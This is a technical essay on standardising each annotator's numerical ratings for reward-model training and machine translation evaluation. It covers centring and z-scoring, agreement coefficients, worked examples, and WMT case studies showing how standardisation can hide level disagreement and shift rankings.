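# Standardising human ratings per annotator for reward models: what it corrects and what it hides

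## What a rating contains and what standardising removes

Per-annotator standardisation re-expresses each numerical rating relative to the average and spread of that annotator's ratings, so that a 60 counts as high from someone who usually gives 40 and as low from someone who usually gives 80. Researchers use it because some people rate harshly, some rate leniently, and some hardly leave the middle of the scale. The adjustment matters most when someone pools ratings from many people to train a model.

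In AI development this usually happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to tune chatbots towards answers that people approve of. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps. People evaluate a model's outputs. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives an output a score meant to match those evaluations. Finally, they train the original model to produce outputs that score highly, so a distortion in the pooled ratings can affect how the finished system behaves. Casper and colleagues write that ratings on a scale are more expressive than comparisons between two outputs, because a comparison doesn't show precisely how strong a preference is. But annotators often don't know how to put a number on quality, and the numbers are more prone to inconsistency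 between annotators.

### From ratings to a reward signal

The direct way to use ratings is regression. If annotator $j$ gives item $i$ the rating $y_{ij}$, and the reward model gives that item the score $r_i$, training minimises the average squared gap $(r_i - y_{ij})^2$. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained models this way on HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot answers that annotators scored on five-point scales. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a reward model for generated images that is also trained on scores for individual outputs.

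The other way goes through pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard reward model from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $k$ is

$$P(i \succ k) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_k}} = \sigma(r_i - r_k),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Training pushes up the probability of the choices people made. Only the difference $r_i - r_k$ enters the formula, so, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. A developer who has only ratings can manufacture pairs from them: the answer with the higher rating becomes the preferred one and the other becomes the rejected one.

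Converting ratings into preference pairs loses information. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on pairs derived from ratings, and the models were comparatively poor. Their later data, in which annotators both rated the answers and chose between them, suggest why. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still leaned consistently towards one of them in 45.5% of cases, and pairs derived from the ratings leave out those preferences.

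Regression performed well against Bradley-Terry when the data for both methods were matched. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones, a regression model trained on helpfulness alone reached 93.0, a plain Bradley-Terry model 91.5, and a Bradley-Terry variant that gives strong preferences more weight 92.7. The best result, 94.1, came from combining the two methods. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the methods on the same underlying answers across a pool of base models and found regression ahead by a large margin. Numerical ratings are therefore still useful, and it matters what they contain.

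### The parts of a rating

A simple account comes from medical measurement, where several clinicians measure the same patients. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each measurement as a sum, which in the notation used here is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + q_i + b_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $q_i$ is the quality of item $i$ relative to that mean, $b_j$ is the annotator's offset (how far this person's ratings lie above or below other people's on the same items), and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The noise term also includes what statisticians call interaction, where an annotator's leaning differs from item to item. For example, if one annotator consistently prefers short answers and the others prefer long ones, that difference is part of $e_{ij}$. Casper and colleagues object to treating disagreement as noise in RLHF, because the majority then wins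 and groups with fewer annotators may lose out.

Annotators also differ in spread, meaning how widely their ratings vary across the same items. A second annotator-specific number $a_j$, which stretches or compresses quality, covers that:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + b_j + a_j q_i + e_{ij}.$$

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, say that corrections commonly assume raters differ by an offset, or by an offset and a spread, and they doubt both assumptions. One reviewer's 0.2 might correspond to another's 0.1 while the first reviewer's 0.3 corresponds to the second's 0.9, and no shift and stretch would align their ratings over the whole scale. Educational testing recognises a wider range of rating habits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists severity, central tendency (scores clustering near the middle), halo (one overall impression influencing the score on every criterion) and drift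 over time as classical findings about people who mark essays. Testing specialists often use Rasch models to estimate severity jointly with the quality of the work. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied this approach to hate-speech ratings and found that language models acting as raters differ systematically from human raters in severity and in their use of the scale.

Even a perfect estimate of the offset $b_j$ would not show how much of it is habit and how much is opinion. Suppose $b_j = h_j + t_j$, where $h_j$ is a habit of writing low or high numbers and $t_j$ is a real opinion that the items are worse or better than other people think. The ratings can determine at most the sum, because raising $h_j$ by ten and lowering $t_j$ by ten leaves every rating unchanged. A formula that uses only the ratings therefore cannot remove the habit and keep the opinion. Separating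 them requires other evidence. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of experts who rated AI safety in mental health, combined average ratings per expert with interviews to distinguish measurement error from genuine differences in the experts' frameworks.

### Four rescaling formulas

Let $\bar y_j$ and $\mathrm{SD}_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of annotator $j$'s ratings, $n_j$ their number, and $R_{ij}$ the rank of item $i$ among them, where the lowest-rated item has rank 1.

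| Method | Rescaled rating | Information about the annotator that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | $y_{ij} - \bar y_j$ | Average level |
| Z-scoring | $(y_{ij} - \bar y_j)/\mathrm{SD}_j$ | Average level and spread |
| Min-max | $(y_{ij} - \min_j)/(\max_j - \min_j)$ | Lowest and highest value used |
| Rank-based | $(R_{ij}-1)/(n_j-1)$ | Everything except order |

Standardising usually means z-scoring. In *QoNext* (2025), for example, more than 70 people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers z-scored each person's ratings, then rescaled the results to 1–5. The rescaled scores look like the original ratings, but a score of 4 no longer means that anyone gave a 4.

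The name "min-max" covers two different operations, so readers need to check which one a paper uses. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) takes the end points of the scale, 1 and 5, as the minimum and maximum for every annotator. This maps all ratings onto 0–1 and leaves every difference between annotators in place. Only the other version, which uses each annotator's own lowest and highest ratings, corrects for scale use, and it is fragile because it depends entirely on those two ratings.

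Every method except centring fails for an annotator who gave every item the same number, because the standard deviation and the range are both zero and all the items tie in a ranking. The analyst has to drop that person or assign a neutral value, and someone who thought every answer was terrible then looks the same as someone who thought every answer was superb. Centring gives both of them zeros without raising an error.

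### A worked example

Four people rate the same four answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Annotator | Raw ratings, answers 1–4 | Mean | SD | Z-scores, answers 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 75 | 11.2 | -1.34, -0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Ben | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 | 22.4 | -1.34, -0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Cara | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 12.5 | 5.6 | -1.34, -0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Dan | 90, 80, 70, 60 | 75 | 11.2 | 1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34 |

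(The standard deviations divide by 4. Dividing by 3, as some software does, would shrink all the z-scores by the same factor.)

Z-scoring makes Ann, Ben and Cara's ratings indistinguishable. That is the right result if they hold the same view of the answers and only use different numbers to express it. But Cara may think that all four answers are unacceptable and that answer 4 is the least bad. If the pass mark is 50, Ann's raw ratings pass all four answers, Ben's pass two and Cara's pass none. After z-scoring, each annotator has two answers above zero and two below. Standardising has erased level disagreement, in which annotators order the items alike but differ on how good or acceptable they are.

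Dan uses the same numbers as Ann, with the same mean and spread, but assigns them to the opposite answers. His z-scores are everyone else's with the signs reversed. Centring, z-scoring, ranking and min-max scaling all preserve this order disagreement, in which annotators differ on which items are better.

Z-scoring also changes how much each person influences the average ratings. Each step up the list of answers raises Ben's raw rating by 20 points, Ann's by 10 and Cara's by 5, so Ben has four times Cara's influence on the gaps between the averages. Centring keeps this difference in influence, while z-scoring removes it. Equal influence is fair if Cara's five-point steps express distinctions as firm as Ben's twenty-point steps. If she thought the four answers were about equally bad and her small steps were close to arbitrary, z-scoring makes those steps count as much as Ben's.

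Converting ratings to ranks removes more information than converting them to z-scores. If Ann had given 60, 61, 62 and 90, her z-scores would be about -0.66, -0.58, -0.50 and 1.73, which still show one answer far ahead of three similar ones. Her ranks would be 1, 2, 3 and 4, the same as before, so the sizes of the gaps are lost. Researchers who work with small panels and coarse scales sometimes accept that loss.

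Real evaluations lose level information in the same way. In *ELQA*, Behzad, Schneider and colleagues (2023) had six raters score answers to questions about English from 1 to 5 for being well formed and for being correct. People had written some of the answers and language models the others. The researchers z-scored each rater's scores separately on each criterion, because some raters could be more generous overall even where they agreed on the ranking of the systems. The five sources came out in the same order either way, which is reassuring about the comparison the researchers wanted to make. But the human answers that users of the website had liked least averaged 4.68 for form and 3.91 for correctness, while their average z-scores were 0.15 and 0.28. The lower raw score became the higher z-score because nearly every source did well on form and several did badly on correctness. A z-score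 shows only where an answer stands among the others that the same rater judged, so it can't be read as a grade.

### Which agreement figures rise by themselves

After standardising, the natural thing to check is whether annotators now agree better. The answer depends heavily on the coefficient.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between items. Liljequist and colleagues distinguish a version for absolute agreement from a version for consistency. Writing $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variances of quality, offset and noise, they are

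$$\mathrm{ICC}_A = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \mathrm{ICC}_C = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Annotator offsets lower the absolute-agreement figure but don't affect the consistency figure. A consistency figure clearly above the absolute one therefore suggests that offsets are present, and Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both. They call the offset a bias, a term that fits their subject, where a patient has one true blood pressure, better than it fits ratings of how helpful an answer is.

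Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$. For numerical ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, shows that this version of alpha is the intraclass correlation for a model with no offset term, so a difference in leniency between raters counts as disagreement. Rank correlation compares only the order in which two people put the items.

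Here are the coefficients for Ann, Ben and Cara, leaving Dan out:

| Coefficient | Raw | Centred | Z-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.16 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | -0.11 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Centring raises absolute agreement and alpha from very poor to respectable, although the annotators' judgements have not changed. Absolute agreement even exceeds the consistency ICC, because centring makes the three annotators' means exactly equal, whereas noise alone would leave them slightly different. Centring does not change the consistency ICC, but z-scoring raises it, because unequal spreads had been lowering it. Neither method changes rank correlation, because both preserve the order of each annotator's ratings.

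With Dan back in the group, the consistency ICC is exactly 0 on both the raw ratings and the z-scores, and the rank correlation averaged over all pairs of annotators is also 0. So standardising sharply raises a coefficient that was low because of Cara, whatever Cara's reasons were, but one that was low because of Dan stays low.

The right coefficient depends on how the ratings will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives the example of selecting photographs. Consistency is enough for picking the highest-rated and lowest-rated faces, but picking faces above a fixed score requires raters to agree in absolute terms. Cronbach's alpha, another common coefficient, measures only consistency.

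Filtering also changes agreement figures. Wang and colleagues raised theirs, a weighted Cohen's kappa, from 0.489 to 0.843 by keeping the three most similar judgments of each task and discarding the tasks on which even those three were far apart. They present this as an effective way to improve agreement, and it is, but the higher figure is little evidence of whether the discarded judgments were mistakes.

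### How much a model can learn

A stronger argument for standardising is that offsets make ratings harder to predict. Suppose that annotators receive items at random, all with the same spread, and that quality, offset and noise are independent with variances of 100, 150 and 150. The reward model has the item as its input and no information about who rated it. The best prediction it can make of a raw rating is $\mu + q_i$, because nothing about the item helps to predict $b_j$ or $e_{ij}$. R-squared, the share of variance in the ratings that the predictions account for, then has a ceiling of

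$$\frac{100}{100+150+150} = 0.25,$$

which is the absolute-agreement ICC again. Without any offsets the ceiling would be $100/250 = 0.40$, the consistency ICC.

Centring does not quite reach 0.40, because the analyst has to estimate each offset from a handful of ratings. If an annotator rated $n$ items, subtracting that person's mean gives

$$y_{ij} - \bar y_j = (q_i - \bar q_j) + (e_{ij} - \bar e_j),$$

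where $\bar q_j$ and $\bar e_j$ are the average quality and average noise over the $n$ items. The offset has gone. In its place is $\bar q_j$, which depends on the other items that this annotator happened to receive, and about those the reward model has no information. Item $i$ itself makes up $1/n$ of that average, so the best prediction from the item alone is $(1-1/n)\,q_i$, with variance $(1-1/n)^2 \times 100$. The centred ratings have a total variance of $(1-1/n)\times(100+150)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the new ceiling:

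$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{(1-1/n)^2 \times 100}{(1-1/n)\times 250} = 0.40\left(1-\frac1n\right).$$

| Ratings per person | Ceiling after centring | Ceiling on raw ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 54 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

(The last row is the number of answers in one rating session of *QoNext*, though its variances are its own.)

With two ratings per person, centring does more harm than good. It helps only when $n$ exceeds the total variance divided by the offset variance, which here is $400/150$, or about 2.7. If offsets make up 5% of the variance, centring helps only above 20 ratings per person. Z-scoring needs even more ratings because it also has to estimate the spread. With two unequal ratings, it always returns -1 and 1, whether the person gave 50 and 51 or 0 and 100.

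This may partly explain a remark that Wang and Shah quote from John Langford, programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." Conference reviewers each read only a few papers, and Wang and Shah cite the remark as a case of too few ratings per person. They also think real miscalibration is more complicated than the correction models allow. Shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimated offset part of the way towards the group average, reduces the small-sample problem.

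The derivation assumes that items are assigned to annotators at random. If one annotator mostly received good answers, $\bar q_j$ is high because of their quality, and centring marks those answers down. Organisers of machine translation contests have had to deal with this problem. An R-squared of 0.32 on centred ratings and one of 0.25 on raw ratings describe predictions of two different quantities, so the higher number does not show that the reward model is better. Given unlimited data and random assignment, regression on either kind of rating would put the items in the same order, but centring needs fewer ratings to get there. Averaging three different people's raw ratings of each item also raises the ceiling, to $100/(100+300/3) = 0.50$. This keeps every annotator's verdict on the overall level but takes three times as many ratings.

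### Two ratings from one person

When the same annotator rated both members of a pair, there is no offset to estimate. Subtracting one rating from the other gives

$$y_{ij} - y_{kj} = (q_i - q_k) + (e_{ij} - e_{kj}),$$

and $b_j$ has cancelled exactly, however few items that person rated. An unequal spread would multiply the quality difference by $a_j$, which changes its size and leaves its sign alone. With the variances used above, quality accounts for 200 of the 500 units of variance in such a difference, or 0.40, with no factor of $1-1/n$. If two different people rated the two answers, their offsets add another 300 units and the share falls to 0.25. Assuming normal distributions, the higher-rated answer is really the better one in about 72% of random pairs when one person rated both, and in about 67% when two people did.

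Z-scoring each annotator's ratings doesn't change which answer wins when a developer pairs ratings from the same annotator. It therefore affects training only if the method also uses the size of the gap between the two ratings, as the Bradley-Terry variant that weights strong preferences does, or if the pairs mix ratings from different people.

The scores in a mixed pair carry some information about which item is better, even when nothing is known about the annotators' scales. Wang and Shah study the hardest case, in which two reviewers with arbitrary scales each score one of two items, assigned at random. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The higher score always comes from the lenient reviewer, so choosing the item with the higher score is right half the time. But the gap between the scores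 is 0.8 when the lenient reviewer has the better item and only 0.4 otherwise. Wang and Shah prove that a randomised rule can use this difference. The rule chooses the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap, and it beats a coin toss for every pair of scales, provided each reviewer scores better items higher. In this example, one of their rules is right about 54% of the time. The advantage is slight, but it contradicts the common belief that only the order within each person's ratings carries information.

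Converting Cara's ratings into pairs has the same outcome as z-scoring them. Her four ratings yield the same six pairs as Ann's. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no natural zero either, so it cannot represent that all four answers fall short. Wang and colleagues let annotators mark that neither response was valid, but excluded those judgments from the training data.

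## Machine translation contests: z-scores when annotators see different items

Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan all rated the same four answers, so any difference between their averages came from them, not the answers. In large evaluations, annotators rarely all rate the same items. At WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, research groups enter translation systems in a contest and human annotators decide which translate best. No annotator has time to read every translation, so each rates a different selection. For several years WMT based its official ranking on z-scores, while the organisers changed how they assigned translations to annotators. WMT is therefore a good place to see what z-scoring does when annotators rate different items.

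### From rankings to a slider

Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, recount that WMT had already used a rating scale in 2006. Annotators scored translations from 1 to 5, and the organisers normalised the scores because people used the scale differently. In 2007 annotators agreed less on such scores than on simple rankings, and in 2008 the organisers dropped the scores.

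In the ranking format that replaced them, an annotator put five translations of the same sentence in order. A ranking has no offset, but it does depend on which translations are compared. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) describes a bias that the organisers knew about. A system lost more often if annotators frequently compared it with a human translation, and it benefited from being compared with a poor system. Rankings also couldn't show how far the best system was from a perfect translation.

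Direct assessment seemed to avoid both difficulties. The annotator sees one translation at a time and uses a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how well it conveys the meaning. WMT tried this in 2016 alongside the official rankings, found that the two methods gave closely correlated results, and made direct assessment the main method in 2017. Unlike rankings, slider scores include each annotator's offset, so the organisers standardised each annotator's ratings.

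Knowles rebuilt the scoring procedure and reproduced most of the official results from 2018 to 2020. An annotator's mean and standard deviation are calculated from everything that person rated, which can include items planted as quality checks, such as human reference translations, which should score high, and references with some words replaced at random, which should score low. After converting each rating to a z-score, the organisers discard the planted references and average the rest for each system. They also exclude anyone who gave every item the same number. They then use significance tests to group the systems into clusters, so that every system in a cluster is significantly worse than the lowest-ranked system in the cluster above.

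### What standardising did for agreement

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested the slider and the z-scores before WMT adopted them. They hired workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to judge how fluent translations were. Each task contained 100 sentences. As hidden checks, some translations appeared twice, and some reappeared with words duplicated in odd places. A careful worker should give a repeated translation about the same score and a damaged one a clearly lower score. The researchers kept only workers for whom a statistical test confirmed that difference, and only 13.1% passed. The test compared each worker's scores only with that worker's other scores, so a harsh worker could pass as easily as a lenient one.

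The researchers measured agreement between workers by grouping the scores into five, four or two categories and calculating kappa. Kappa is 0 when workers agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Categories | Raw, all workers | Raw, careful workers | Z-scored, all workers | Z-scored, careful workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.127 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.174 | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.260 |
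| 2 | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.510 | 0.475 |

The abstract reports a gain of up to 0.144, which is the difference, with two categories, between all workers' raw ratings and the careful workers' z-scores. Quality control accounted for 0.004 of that gain and standardising for the other 0.140. Standardising also accounted for most of the gain with four and five categories. Quality control improved how well workers agreed with themselves when a translation came up twice, raising the five-category kappa from 0.496 to 0.647.

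When all workers were included, standardising their ratings made almost no difference to agreement with five categories, lowered it with four, and raised it with two, to above the level that the careful workers reached. It would be strange if including people who had failed the check made ratings more trustworthy, and Graham and colleagues point to this rise as a reason for caution.

The category boundaries also changed. For raw ratings they were fixed points on the slider, while for z-scores they were percentiles of all the scores together, so with two categories the boundary was the median. Two workers who both placed a fairly good translation in the upper half of the slider would agree under the first rule but might not under the second. The changes in kappa therefore combine the effects of standardising and of the new boundaries. I read the careful workers' figures as decent evidence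 that differences in scale use were lowering agreement, but not as a measurement of how much.

### A balanced mix of translations

In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues later repeated part of the 2012 contest with crowd workers. Each 100-sentence task contained roughly equal numbers of translations from each system. After quality control, they had about 1,280 ratings of meaning for each of twelve Spanish-to-English systems. The raw averages and the average z-scores put the twelve in the same order, apart from ties. Among eleven English-to-Spanish systems, one moved up two places, and the bottom four, which were within 0.6 points of one another, changed order.

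The additive account of a rating shows why so little happened. With many ratings the noise averages out, and system $s$ ends up with

$$\text{raw average} = \mu + q_s + \bar b_s, \qquad \text{centred average} = q_s - \bar c_s.$$

Here $q_s$ is the average quality of the system's translations, $\bar b_s$ is the average offset of the people who rated them, and $\bar c_s$ is the average quality of the full sets of translations those people rated. When every annotator rates all the systems in equal proportions, $\bar b_s$ is the same for every system and $\bar c_s$ is nearly the same, so neither can change the ranking. Z-scoring is then safe but hardly needed for the ranking. It may still help with significance testing, since Graham and colleagues consider tests on standardised scores more robust than tests on raw ones.

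If annotators receive different mixes of systems, both terms matter. The raw ranking then favours systems that happened to be rated by lenient annotators, while the standardised ranking favours systems whose annotators happened to rate them alongside weak ones. Graham and colleagues expected standardising to have a larger effect when the mix of systems was not balanced across annotators. The effect was larger, but part of it was error.

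### Lenient annotators or better translations

Knowles considers two annotators, X and Y, who rate entirely different sentences. If X's ratings have the higher average, X may be more lenient, or X may have received better translations. In the second case, the two could be equally strict, or Y could even be more lenient. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether z-scoring has removed a difference between the annotators, a difference between the translations, or some of each.

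Her example follows one translation with a raw rating of 50 through three tasks. (The standard deviations here divide by 3, as WMT's software does.)

| Ratings in the task | Mean | SD | Z-score of a 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 50 | 20.4 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 37.5 | 32.3 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | 62.5 | 32.3 | -0.39 |

These numbers could have come from three annotators with different habits, or from one annotator with consistent habits whose second task included a damaged reference and whose third included a good human translation.

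This began to matter in 2019, when WMT introduced document context. Until then annotators had rated isolated sentences in random order, which hides some errors, such as a pronoun that looks fine until the reader knows who the text is about. In the new format, annotators read one system's translation of a document and rated it sentence by sentence. The organisers filled each task by drawing documents at random from all systems' translations until they had up to 70 sentences, then added quality checks. With ten or more systems and documents often longer than ten sentences, a task usually couldn't include every system.

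In the 2019 English-to-Lithuanian contest, two systems, MSRA-MASS-c and online-A, each appeared in 44 tasks. The human translation, which annotators rated highly throughout, shared 29 of those tasks with MSRA-MASS-c and only 19 with online-A. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that a task consists of seven equally long documents, and that the human translation scores 30 points higher than a machine translation would have in its place. It raises the task's average by about 4.3 points, so centring subtracts an extra 4.3 points from every other translation in the task. Sharing ten more of its 44 tasks with the human translation would therefore lower MSRA-MASS-c's average by about one point relative to online-A. In the Spanish-to-English ranking, a one-point difference would have been enough to reorder several neighbouring systems.

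### Removing a system from the contest

If z-scores corrected only for differences between annotators, deleting one system's ratings and recalculating the z-scores should leave the other systems in the same order. Knowles tested this on 21 rankings from evaluations of isolated sentences and 25 from evaluations with document context, all from the 2018 to 2020 contests.

| Ratings removed | Order changed: isolated sentences | Order changed: documents | Clusters changed: isolated sentences | Clusters changed: documents |
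|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 12 of 25 |
| Top system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 1 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
| Bottom system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 3 of 21 | 10 of 25 |

Removing ratings also leaves less data for estimating each mean, which could cause some instability by itself. So Knowles ran a second version in which she kept the human translations but divided their raw ratings by numbers from 1.25 to 10, as if a mediocre or terrible system had taken their place. The document rankings again changed more often than the rankings of isolated sentences, but more of the latter also changed the further she lowered the human ratings. Almost all of the isolated-sentence tasks included every system, but not always in exactly equal proportions, and an extreme outlier magnifies even a slight imbalance.

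Many of the changes were small, such as two close neighbours swapping places or one significance line appearing, but a few would have altered a headline result. In the 2020 Chinese-to-English contest, the organisers had declared VolcTrans significantly better than every other system, based on about 2,000 ratings per system. As Knowles lowered the ratings of the human translations, VolcTrans fell in the ranking and its cluster merged with the one below. In that year's English-to-German contest, the ratings of AFRL and PROMT_NMT were unchanged, but their relative positions still depended on the divisor. With some divisors, either one was significantly better than the other, and with others they shared a cluster with either one ahead.

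"Per annotator" also did not always mean per person. In data from Appraise, one of WMT's annotation platforms, each annotator identifier belongs to a task, so someone who completed five tasks counted as five annotators, each with a mean based on a single batch of documents. This made the z-scores more sensitive to the item mix, but it can't be the whole explanation, because on Mechanical Turk, removing the human ratings reordered all seven document rankings from 2020.

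Raw averages would always pass Knowles's test, because deleting one system's ratings doesn't change any other system's raw average. The raw ranking could still be wrong. When the tasks are unbalanced, a system can benefit from lenient annotators, and deleting a competitor would not reveal this. Her results show that the standardised document rankings depended on which systems happened to appear together, but not that the organisers should have used raw scores.

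Neither kind of score removes the unfairness that arises when systems are judged on documents of different difficulty. When Knowles compared average ratings by document, some documents were hard for nearly every machine system and others were easy for nearly all. The ranking of two systems of similar quality could therefore depend on which documents annotators had read. Her simplest proposal is to have annotators score all systems on the same documents. She also suggests giving every annotator a common calibration set, then using the mean and standard deviation of each person's ratings on that set to standardise the rest of their ratings.

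### Seventeen people and the same hundred sentences

In 2022, WMT collected calibration sets for six language pairs. Each set contained about 100 sentences, which annotators rated in the same order and context, before or after their other work. Since everyone rated the same items, differences in these ratings could no longer come from the item mix. The organisers had also labelled the slider with seven tick marks and descriptions running from no meaning preserved to perfect meaning and grammar.

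Knowles and Lo analysed the results, using the 17 English-to-Japanese annotators as their main example. One never gave a score below 52, although most of the others gave some translations less than 25. Knowles and Lo say z-scores are meant to solve this sort of problem, provided that the annotator's scores correlate well with other people's. This annotator's didn't, and the rank correlation with one colleague was -0.10, the lowest of any pair in the group. Over 95 sentences, a value that close to zero suggests no relationship rather than opposite tastes. Z-scoring would give this annotator the same average and spread as everyone else, but their ranking of the translations would still be almost unrelated to that colleague's.

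Another annotator gave two scores of 83, 18 of 84, 51 of 85, 27 of 86 and two of 87. The standard deviation of those ratings is about 0.78, so moving the slider by one point changes the z-score by about 1.3. For an annotator with a standard deviation of 25, the same change takes 32 points. According to Graham and colleagues' 2013 paper, one point on their slider was about six pixels wide. The annotator may have made careful distinctions within those few points, but it seems at least as likely that they meant "about 85" every time and didn't place the slider precisely. In that case, z-scoring makes small hand movements look like strong opinions. WMT's rule would not exclude this annotator, because it excludes only those whose standard deviation is exactly zero.

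Z-scoring also preserves the shape of each annotator's distribution, because it only shifts and rescales the scores. Some annotators' ratings formed a single hump. One person gave mostly very high or very low scores, and another gave many high scores and few low ones while still using most of the scale. Others treated the slider as a short list of options. One of them placed 53 of 100 scores between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34, all close to the tick marks. In earlier contests, when the slider had marks at every quarter, the scores of such annotators clustered around the quarters, so the interface produced part of what looks like personal style.

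How much annotators agreed on the order of translations varied widely between languages. For English to Czech, the median rank correlation between two annotators was 0.48 and the highest was 0.80. The median was 0.25 for English to Japanese, 0.19 for English to German and 0.14 for English to Chinese. Low agreement limits what standardising can achieve, because shifting and stretching scores cannot change a Pearson correlation. When everyone rates the same items, the consistency ICC of the z-scores equals the average Pearson correlation between pairs of annotators. In the Japanese group the median Pearson correlation was 0.27. If the average was close to that, z-scoring could remove every difference in offset and spread and still leave agreement at around a quarter, because most of the disagreement in this group was about which translations were better.

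### Normalising from a calibration set

The mean and standard deviation for a z-score can come from a single task, all of an annotator's ratings, or the calibration set. Knowles and Lo compared these options on the same annotators. For annotators who had done many tasks, the average over all their ratings was similar to their average on the calibration set, but their averages on individual tasks differed much more. We can't tell from the data whether this happened because the tasks differed in quality or because the annotators were inconsistent.

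WMT's per-task z-scoring can also change the order of a person's own ratings, which per-annotator z-scoring preserves. If someone gives two translations the same score in different tasks, their z-scores will usually differ. Knowles and Lo found that the rank correlation between raw ratings and per-task z-scores stayed above 0.9 for most annotators, but fell to 0.76 in the most extreme case.

Either of the other options prevents that. Only the calibration set also removes the effect of the item mix, because every annotator's mean then comes from the same translations. The set provides only 100 ratings per annotator, but if those ratings scatter by 20 points around the annotator's usual level for items of that quality, the offset is still known to within about two points (the standard error is $20/\sqrt{100}$). Knowles and Lo's comparison covers averages and correlations but not new system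 rankings, so it doesn't show how much the winners would have changed.

The method also assumes that people rate the calibration set as they rate everything else. Knowles and Lo found by visual inspection that annotators' scores kept roughly the same range, shape and clustering in their other tasks. But they also found that annotators scored an unchanged sentence slightly lower when the preceding sentences in the document were deliberately damaged translations. So an item's raw rating can depend on its neighbours, and a mean from the calibration set doesn't correct for that.

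The calibration set adds proportionally less work when annotators go on to complete more tasks. English-to-Chinese annotators completed a median of 18 further tasks, compared with four for English-to-Japanese annotators. Ten English-to-Czech annotators rated only the calibration set. The organisers also have to record which person completed which task.

Researchers could use a calibration set to choose annotators instead of rescaling their scores. Knowles and Lo mention keeping only people who use the slider in similar ways or whose ratings correlate well, but caution that a translation that is ideal in one dialect may be wrong in another. A filter for agreement could therefore remove speakers of the less common dialect. Rescaling has a similar problem, because a calibration set measures an annotator's offset without separating habit from opinion.

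Clearer instructions would address the problem before annotators start scoring. An annotator who uses the whole slider and one who stays at the tick marks are both interpreting the task reasonably, because nobody told them which to do. Knowles and Lo suggest telling them, or showing them sample translations with the approximate range of scores each should receive.

### Metrics that learn from z-scores

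Researchers also use WMT's z-scores to judge automatic metrics, partly by how well a metric's scores correlate with the systems' average z-scores. These metrics are programs that score translations without a human annotator. Knowles points out that the correlation doesn't count two systems as tied when they are in the same cluster. Swapping the order of two systems that the significance test couldn't separate can therefore make one metric look better than another.

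Some metrics also learn directly from standardised ratings. Maddela, Dou and colleagues (2022) report in *LENS* that the translation metrics COMET and BLEURT train on z-scored human ratings, and that their own metric does the same for text simplification, the task of rewriting sentences to make them easier to read. Such a metric is close to a reward model. If its training data contain z-scores calculated per task, two identical ratings from the same person can become different targets for reasons absent from the metric's input.

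LENS avoided much of the item-mix problem by showing annotators the competing versions of a sentence together, often more than 20 of them. Annotators could move the versions up and down while scoring each from 0 to 100. For the training data, five annotators rated each of 2,400 simplifications by 24 systems, and Krippendorff's alpha on the z-scores was 0.70. In a newer collection, with three ratings for each of 360 simplifications, alpha was 0.32.

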